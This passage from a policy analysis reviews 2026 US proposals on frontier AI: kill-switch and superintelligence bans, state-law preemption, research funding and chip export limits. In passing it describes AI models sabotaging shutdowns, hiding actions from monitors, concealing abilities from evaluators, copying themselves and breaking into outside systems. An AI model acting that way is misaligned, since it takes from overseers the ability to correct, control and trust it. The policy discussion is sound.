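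The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court and, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, would not have to wait for a final order. But the bill sets no end date for a shutdown order, whereas a FRONTIER Act order expires unless the commerce secretary renews it.

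The penalty for disobeying a shutdown order is up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year from its models, but a little over a third of the daily revenue of one earning $20 billion. The larger company might decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than shutting down the model.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the department could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on risk alone. The incident requirement makes the Kill Switch Act harder to abuse, but it also delays the response to a danger that officials can see coming.

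The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is surprising because the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The published text is dated July 13, apparently before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may have been thinking of harmless laboratory exercises. The government could argue that a test is no longer "structured" once the models have escaped from it. Limiting the exclusion to tests that affect only the developer's own systems would be simpler.

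As under the FRONTIER Act, an order would not stop copies that others had already downloaded. A developer that only offered a model for download would probably fall outside the bill, since it would not be running a service. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself would also be exempt, unless it sold access to others.

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with a summary but no full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would bar any person or company from developing or deploying a superintelligence. It would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up reviews of new models.

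A person who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

With penalties like these, the definition has to be clear, and the definitions in American proposals differ a good deal:

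| Text | What the system has to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of the 2026 defense bill (AGI) | Potentially match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | The Pentagon plans for it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (superintelligence) | Work alone for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, *and* potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control | The Energy Department studies it and proposes options |
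| Sanders–Casar summary (superintelligence) | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, *or* be able to disempower humanity | Ban |

The Sanders-Casar bill has the heaviest penalties and one of the broadest definitions of a banned system. Frontier models already match or exceed people on many kinds of task, and a prosecutor could argue that these make up "a broad range". The ban would then cover products that companies already sell. Sanders and Casar probably don't intend this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office with the summary, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. But it also includes systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

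The second half of the summary's definition is closer to what the sponsors fear. It covers a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Nobody can test for this directly, but evaluators could test whether a model has some of the necessary abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, raising money and copying itself to other computers, and then judge whether those abilities would be enough together. "Undermining" also needs limits, because a model that could break into one government website might arguably qualify.

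Sanders and Casar would give the new agency an advisory board of independent experts. Such an agency could turn the definition into specific tests and update them as models change. Specific tests would also help with a constitutional problem, since courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits.

Tests alone can't enforce a ban on development, because a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training. A practical ban would need earlier limits, such as a cap on the computing used for training, or tests at fixed points during training with an order to stop if scores were too high. Large training runs are fairly easy for officials to detect because they need huge data centers, many chips and a lot of electricity. Officials would have much more trouble detecting a smaller run that used better methods, or a company that made an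 existing model more capable with further training and tools. A model might also hide its abilities from evaluators, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists as a form of "scheming".

If a new AI agency worked at the same speed as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the pause on advanced development would last about two and a half years. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. The summary doesn't define "advanced", so it is unclear whether safety researchers could keep training experimental models during the pause, or whether a company could train a better model for reading medical scans.

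### Banning recursive self-improvement

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who also wants a select committee on AI, has suggested banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. The ban would apply to an activity rather than a level of ability, so it would not require a definition of "superhuman". It would also target the process that many researchers expect to make AI progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

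Recursive self-improvement is still hard to define. OpenAI's blueprint describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and identifies early signs of it in current systems. A ban based on that definition would stop AI engineers from using coding assistants, and could also stop long-established methods, such as using software to search for better model designs.

Limiting the ban to work done "without people" avoids this but makes the ban easy to evade. Suppose a company's agents designed 1,000 experiments overnight, ran them and built the best results into the next model. If an engineer clicked "approve" each morning, the company could claim that a person was in charge. The law would have to specify what the person must understand and be able to change. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act takes this approach by letting CAISI set a required level of human oversight.

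Khan observes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone yet. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measurements with developers' help. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark will decide what counts as dangerous, so a public body should have the final say on the benchmark.

Violations would be harder to detect than those of a superintelligence ban that relied on monitoring large training runs, because the work can happen entirely inside one company, in many small experiments, with no release to investigate. Regulators would need inspectors on site, access to the agents' logs or an employee willing to report a violation. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended two measures that would help: embedding evaluators in companies during development and internal use, and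 requiring that the reasoning agents write down as they work be preserved.

### Irreversible harm and racing companies

The main argument for blocking or banning models is that some harms can't be undone. Courts can order compensation for a data breach, and a regulator can recall a faulty product. Neither remedy helps if a system permanently escapes human control or someone uses it to release an engineered virus, so the law has to prevent such harms before they first occur.

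Opponents reply that delay also does permanent harm. If more advanced AI would speed up the search for a cancer treatment by two years, a two-year pause would lead to the deaths of patients whom the treatment could have saved. They also point out that almost any new technology could lead to a catastrophe if someone imagines a long enough chain of events, so legislators need evidence of a particular danger. This second argument was fairly strong in 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside systems, though those incidents were far from catastrophic.

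Supporters also argue that companies can't stop on their own. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he favored trying to slow down if other countries did. If both men are sincere, each may keep going only because he expects others to. A law that bound every American developer would remove part of that pressure.

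Sanders's office says that no leading company has taken meaningful steps to honor its earlier promises to stop if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI reportedly paused some internal work on its Astra model in August. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and a company that expects a rival to catch up within weeks has good reason to keep such pauses short.

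### Competition, state power and definitions

The objection senators raised most often at the September hearing concerned China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, said the United States must stay competitive, Roll Call reported. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the first superintelligence might belong to the Chinese government.

Supporters of a ban answer that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. The Sanders–Casar bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop others. China's leaders also have reasons to fear a system they can't control. These are good arguments for negotiating but weaker ones for stopping first. A pause that outlasted the American lead would leave the government with less to offer in negotiations, and export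 controls slow a rival without stopping it. Laws that only require testing or a shutdown capability are much less open to this objection because they delay development only a little.

Many people also distrust a government with the power to decide which models may exist. An administration could threaten to block a company's product to punish its executives for their politics, or approve a favored competitor's model first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand every frontier model's parameters, which would make the department a prime target for spies. The department would also have to propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Citizens might find it hard to vote out a government that owned the most capable AI system.

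Sponsors of these bills can point out that the executive branch already uses such power. The Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's models in June without a statute written for the purpose. A law that required written reasons, set time limits and allowed an early appeal to a judge could make that power harder to abuse than it is now, depending on its details. None of the proposals has all three protections in full.

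The problem of definition is hardest to solve for the outright bans. Countries can verify limits on nuclear weapons partly because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no comparable measurement exists for superintelligence. Legislators could ban something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size, but this would stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. Supporters would accept these errors to prevent an irreversible disaster. That is a reasonable trade for someone who thinks the disaster is likely, but the same gap in evidence makes it hard to persuade anyone else.

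Supporters of these proposals currently need to persuade the president and the House speaker, among others. Solender reports that in September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. At the end of the month, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a commitment to certain safety values. He described it as "morally binding", which means courts cannot enforce it.

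### Seeking a halt in court

On November 12, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, a step Congress had not taken. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

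California judges can order a company to stop an unfair practice before it injures anyone, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But they must show that they have lost their own money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it ruled that diverting staff time to fight a harmful practice can count as such a loss. Even if the nonprofits meet this requirement, a judge who granted their request would have to define "most advanced", decide how to detect violations and supervise five of the world's largest AI developers without a technical staff. The plaintiffs are more likely to obtain internal documents about the risks, as plaintiffs suing tobacco companies eventually did.

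## Federal override of state AI laws

The only American statutes written for frontier models are state laws. Congress could displace them, which is called *preemption*, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Members of Congress and the Trump administration have attempted this repeatedly since 2025, each time with a different scope. None of the bills had become law by December 2026.

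### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state requires developers to report a serious incident within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law that allows 72. If the federal law is a *floor*, the state's deadline still applies, so the company has 24 hours to report to the state and 72 to report to the federal government. If the federal law is a *ceiling*, the state can't enforce its deadline, and the company can take 72 hours.

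The two designs differ most where state law is stricter than federal law. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so a 72-hour federal deadline would speed up reporting under either design. A ceiling would also spare developers a separate report to California.

When Congress doesn't make clear whether a federal law overrides state law, courts decide. They set aside a state rule if a company can't obey both laws, or if the rule interferes with what Congress wanted. The outcome of the second test is hard to predict. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit against Honda over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, even though the statute preserved injured people's right to sue. A bill meant to set only minimum standards therefore has to say explicitly that states may go further.

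Congress can also combine the designs. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set stricter emission standards for new cars if the federal government grants a waiver, and other states can copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules instead of 50. The main AI proposals don't include an arrangement like this.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including rules for hiring software and for frontier developers. States could keep laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The ban included no federal duties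 to replace the state ones.

Senate rules let a budget bill pass without a filibuster only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for some laws, such as those protecting children. She then abandoned the deal and forced a vote on removing the whole provision. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

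The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn later proposed a national AI framework. The vote is good evidence that senators would not accept a broad freeze on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them, but weaker evidence that they oppose preemption in general.

### The executive order of December 2025

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill did not include it. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead.

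The order required the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to sue states over their AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal rules or was otherwise illegal. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose the federal broadband grant money left over after paying for new networks, roughly $20 billion nationwide. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

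The order also asked two regulators to look for ways to override state laws, and asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill should not override state laws on child safety or on states' own purchase and use of AI, or most state rules on data centers. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

The order did not itself displace any state law. The president can tell federal officials what to do, but only the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and rules that Congress has authorized an agency to make can override state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal preemption move since the order, arguing similarly that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The threat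 to funding is also open to challenge, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly before states accept the money. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 and attached no condition about AI laws.

The political effect varied by state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the next spring. In February 2026, the White House told legislators in Republican-led Utah that it opposed a transparency bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, and the bill did not become law that session. The administration's pressure may therefore matter most in states that its own party runs.

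### A freeze on rules for development

The June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (published in full by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), was much narrower than the moratorium. It proposed to bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before release, such as choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate a model's release and use, apply their general laws and let injured people sue.

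A single statute can fall on both sides of that line. California could probably still have required a report when a released model escaped control, but not when an unreleased one escaped during testing. Models used only inside a company were harder to classify, because the section defined release as making a model "available for use" without specifying to whom. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state could regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a rule that forced the company to train or test it differently might count as regulating development. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

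The draft offered federal transparency rules and audits in return for the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes this as an attempt to make the trade politically workable. But the audit section would have expired on the same day as the freeze, and companies would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so mandatory audits might have covered only two of the three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft.

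A three-year limit also does not guarantee that a federal override of state AI laws would be temporary. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### Three functions in the FRONTIER Act

When the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill in July, they replaced the freeze with a list. Under section 9 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

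- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them
- outside audits and verification related to those risks
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June freeze, but it has no expiration date.

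The word "new" could cause years of litigation. It might mean only duties that states add after the federal law passes, which would spare SB 53, or any duty beyond the federal ones, which would not. A summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, issued for the sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets, so the sponsors evidently intended the second meaning. But judges look first at the text and don't have to follow a summary.

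The list covers disclosure, audit and reporting rules, so a state could apparently still ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's original bill would have done. But it could not make the developer publish the test results that would show whether the ban applied. A developer would still argue that the ban obstructed the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. That matters because the July bill has no such protections.

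### The turn toward a floor

Both House proposals of November 2026, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let states go further than federal law. The 24-hour deadline in the earlier example would stand.

Developers would lose the uniformity that many of them wanted from a federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte had promoted the July bill as a single national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A floor can still remove some duplication if states choose to accept federal paperwork, as SB 53 already allows for incident reports.

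### How much of a patchwork there is

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, a figure that supporters of override often cite. Most of those bills died, and many of the rest dealt with subjects such as deepfakes or government agencies. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers manage or disclose catastrophic risks. Virginia considered licensing verifiers but settled for a study.

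The three laws use the same compute threshold and largely the same definitions. The table, based mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, shows what a large developer has to do where the laws differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois | To satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | One audit a year |
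| Filing on ownership and business details | Not required | Required | Required | Two filings |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | — |

A developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. The state laws have mostly the same requirements, and the extra cost comes from filing similar documents with several agencies. Differing interpretations could cause more trouble. New York's enforcement office might reject a safety framework as too vague after California had accepted it, and the company would then have to rewrite a document that governs its work everywhere.

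No widely cited estimate covers the cost of these three laws alone. The closest well-known figure is a 2022 estimate by ITIF, the think tank that criticized South Korea's act, that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF, which receives funding from large technology companies, scaled up earlier estimates of what privacy rules cost businesses and assumed that every state would pass its own law. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws because they apply to a handful of developers, while privacy laws apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses.

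A rough calculation gives a better sense of scale. Suppose each state's law required ten full-time employees at $300,000 each, with no shared work between states:

10 × $300,000 = $3 million per state per year

For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, three such laws would cost $9 million, or 1.8 percent of revenue. Twenty would cost $60 million, or 12 percent. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 20 laws would cost 0.3 percent. The patchwork argument therefore applies mainly to smaller developers and to laws that states might pass later.

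The case for federal override is stronger for rules about how people use AI, where states differ more. A company that sells hiring software, for example, may face different duties in Colorado, Illinois and New York City. But the June draft and the July bill would both leave most such rules alone and override state laws in the area where those laws are most alike.

Supporters of override have a better argument about who gets to decide. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Texans, for example, could be affected by a California law even though they can't vote for California's legislators. Override would fix this if Congress also wrote a national rule.

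### What happens when only Congress may act

Congress has a poor record of passing AI legislation. It rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 without passing rules of its own. In late September 2026, when the Senate's safety talks stalled, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Over roughly the same period, three states passed laws on frontier AI.

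Congress has also relied on the states for much of its drafting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft's frontier rules borrowed heavily from state laws, and that Illinois's audit requirement was the closest parallel to the draft's system of verifiers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* similarly describes the draft as nationalizing a model that states were still working out. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would have had much less state experience to draw on.

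A ceiling creates a gap wherever federal duties are narrower than the state duties they displace. The July bill has several such gaps. For example, it bans state reporting rules for incidents involving any "AI model", but itself requires reports only of incidents involving frontier models. Under the bill, neither the federal government nor any state could have required a report of the Anthropic break-in that didn't involve a frontier model.

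The July bill would also leave out some companies that California's law covers, because the two measure company size differently. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. California requires it to publish a safety framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The July bill would not, because its spending is below $1 billion. If the federal law displaced California's, the company could take its framework down.

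The bill's timing could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 has no delayed start, so if the bill passed in July 2027, Illinois could lose its power to require audits before those audits began in 2028. No company would need a federally licensed verifier until late December 2028, though the bill's simpler yearly audits could start sooner. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

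Banking shows the risk of overriding state laws with weak federal rules. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from most state laws against predatory mortgages while imposing only limited rules of its own. The exemption was one of many influences on mortgage lending, but it stopped states from acting while federal officials did little. After the financial crisis, Congress cut back the regulator's power to override state law. Medical devices are a better precedent for override. Federal law shields makers of the riskiest devices from many state requirements, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence that a device is safe and effective.

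State laws also give Congress leverage. A company that would otherwise oppose any federal regulation may accept it to avoid dealing with many states. If Congress overrides state laws first and promises to impose federal duties later, the company has much less reason to agree to those duties.

### Interstate commerce in court

Opponents of state AI laws can also ask judges to strike them down. One argument rests on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Courts have long read that power as implicitly barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

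The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California ban on selling pork from animals kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, and producers complained that the state was effectively regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court ruled against them, rejecting the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

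SB 53 would be difficult to challenge on interstate commerce grounds. The law treats companies from every state alike, and many of the companies it covers are Californian, so it is hard to portray as protectionist. A developer could still try to show that the burden on national commerce clearly outweighs the local benefit, but the overlap between the three state laws would weaken that claim. A future state law that conflicted with California's would be easier to challenge.

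### Free speech in court

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to make people speak. States can usually require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, such as a product's ingredients. Courts are more suspicious when a state makes a company give its opinion on a controversial subject.

Two 2024 decisions by a federal appeals court show how courts could block requirements for safety frameworks. One stopped California from making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions about catastrophes that may never happen. California's best answer is that its law concerns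 dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not which lawful speech people should see. Rules that require only facts, such as the date and nature of an incident, are legally safer than rules that require a company to assess its own risks.

Laws about what AI produces have fared worse. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

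Courts have issued few rulings on disclosure requirements for AI developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged California's law on training-data disclosure, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

The administration's test case was Colorado, where a 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, raising free speech and interstate commerce claims. The Justice Department joined the case with a different argument, that the law denied people equal protection. Colorado legislators replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court had ruled on any of these constitutional claims. The suit may have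 contributed to that change.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 is constitutional. Congress could settle whether these laws burden interstate trade too much, because it can authorize states to impose such burdens. A federal law that set minimum standards and clearly preserved stricter state laws would probably give that authorization. It would not protect the state laws from a First Amendment challenge, which a federal disclosure law would also face.

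## Public research money, computing and chip export controls

A legislature can influence AI, without imposing obligations on the companies that build models, by funding research and computing and by deciding which countries may buy the chips. Congress has tried both, often through the annual defense bill.

### Authorized money and real money

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 was part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and required NIST to write its AI risk management framework. It also directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, to support a network of AI research institutes. The act authorized about $6.3 billion over five years, $4.8 billion of it for NSF.

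The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidize factories. Its research title authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years and made AI a priority of a new NSF directorate that helps turn research into products.

NSF has received far less than that. An *authorization* lets an agency run a program and states how much Congress thinks it should cost. The agency can't spend anything until Congress also passes an *appropriation*, usually for one year at a time. The 2022 act appropriated the semiconductor money itself but left most of the research money to later spending bills. For fiscal 2023 through 2026 it authorized about $62 billion for NSF, and Congress appropriated about $37 billion:

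$62 billion − $37 billion = $25 billion

The gap between the funding Congress authorized for NSF and the amount it appropriated grew from about $2 billion in the first year to $9 billion in the fourth, when NSF got $8.75 billion instead of $17.8 billion. Congress can authorize generous funding without taking money from other programs, but in a spending bill NSF competes with those programs for a limited total, which a 2023 budget deal held down for two years.

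For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress cut it by only about 3 percent. But the executive branch also decides who gets the money, and in 2025 NSF canceled more than 1,500 grants, including some for research on misinformation. Courts restored some of the grants. A laboratory that loses a grant mid-project may have to let students and staff go, and they won't necessarily return if Congress appropriates more the next year.

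### Computing for scientists

The 2020 act also set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and models for researchers who can't afford their own. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started a much smaller pilot a year later, combining time on government supercomputers with donations from companies, such as $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. American researchers and teachers apply by describing their project and pay nothing if NSF accepts it. The pilot had supported more than 600 projects by late 2025.

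Congress was slower to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis. Axios (2024) reported that a bill to do so was among those left out of the December 2024 defense bill. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, who now back different bills on frontier AI, reintroduced the NAIRR bill together in 2025.

The Genesis Mission, by contrast, mainly serves the national laboratories and their partners in universities and industry. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories, and train AI models on the data to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. Congress had provided $150 million for similar work that July, and in December the department announced investments of more than $320 million.

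Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, or roughly $250 million a day. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of NAIRR's proposed yearly budget of about $430 million in less than two days. The comparison slightly understates Genesis's computing resources, because the national laboratories already own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nvidia and Oracle also agreed in 2025 to help build a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

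Europe's plans are on a similar scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has since enlarged the plan. Private investors would pay most of the cost. When the plan was announced, xAI already had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis.

Most of the chips for these centers would probably come from American companies, so Europe's plans also depend on American export policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

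### What public money can change

Public money on this scale can't buy a place among the frontier developers. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. A model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

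At $2 an hour, a training run of this size costs about $140 million. NAIRR's proposed budget would pay for three such runs a year, with nothing left for other projects. The same annual budget would pay for about 31,000 experiments of 10^22 operations each. Those experiments are large enough to study how models learn or why a safety method fails, so a public program gets more from many small projects than from one large model.

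Governments can also pay for things that companies later build on. Since 1971 scientists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which American agencies helped fund for decades. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, on about 170,000 of them. No company would have had much reason to start such a collection in 1971 and give it away. However, the funders could not have known that AI would be its most famous use, so the example is better evidence for funding science broadly than for a legislature's ability to steer research.

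Independent expertise is easier to aim for. Doctoral students who learn to test models on public computers could later work for CAISI or an auditor. This would enlarge the small pool of evaluators that the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to draw on.

### Can safety research ease the conflict?

Government support for AI safety research has been small. In 2023, NSF set up a $20 million program on the safety of machine-learning systems, and a philanthropic foundation provided a quarter of the money. By comparison, NSF says it invests more than $700 million in AI every year. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. These figures leave out much relevant work, such as research on reliability or computer security, but even a generous count would be far below what companies spend on making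 models more capable.

Companies do their own safety research, but their priorities can change. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it dissolved the team ten months later.

Supporters of public funding say faster safety research could reduce the conflict between progress and caution. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose an AI system will be ready in three years, but the new control method needed to release it safely will take six. Developers would have to wait three years or release the system without the method. If public money doubled the speed of safety research, the method would be ready at the same time as the system.

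But safety research can also make models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly for safety reasons, developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. The technique later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market. In the example, suppose the extra safety research also made capabilities advance 20 percent faster. The dangerous AI would arrive in two and a half years, leaving a wait of six months, which is still much better than three years. But if the money sped up safety research by only 10 percent and capabilities by 50 percent, the wait would grow to almost three and a half years. Funders should therefore prefer work that does little to make models more capable, such as tests for deception or better sandboxes.

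Doubling the budget won't necessarily double the speed of this research, because few people can supervise it and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If AI agents do more of the work, computing might become the main limit, which would make a public resource like NAIRR more valuable. But developers have far more computing power and can use the same agents to improve their models.

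Even a successful method helps only if developers use it and outsiders can tell whether it works. More research would make rules like those in the SAFE AI Act cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, but the rules would still be needed because a company competing closely with others may skip even a cheap precaution.

### The chip provisions of the 2027 defense bill

Export controls deny computing power to rivals. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 under powers that Congress delegated in 2018. The policy has changed often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

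Congress may now put some of the limits into law. On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it contains versions of three chip bills. The House could vote within days, but neither chamber had yet passed the final text. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, had been the last lawmaker whose approval the chip provisions needed.

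The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the ban would end around June 2028. Before licensing a sale of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to assure Congress of several things, including that the sale would not reduce supplies for American buyers, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress would have 30 days to block the license.

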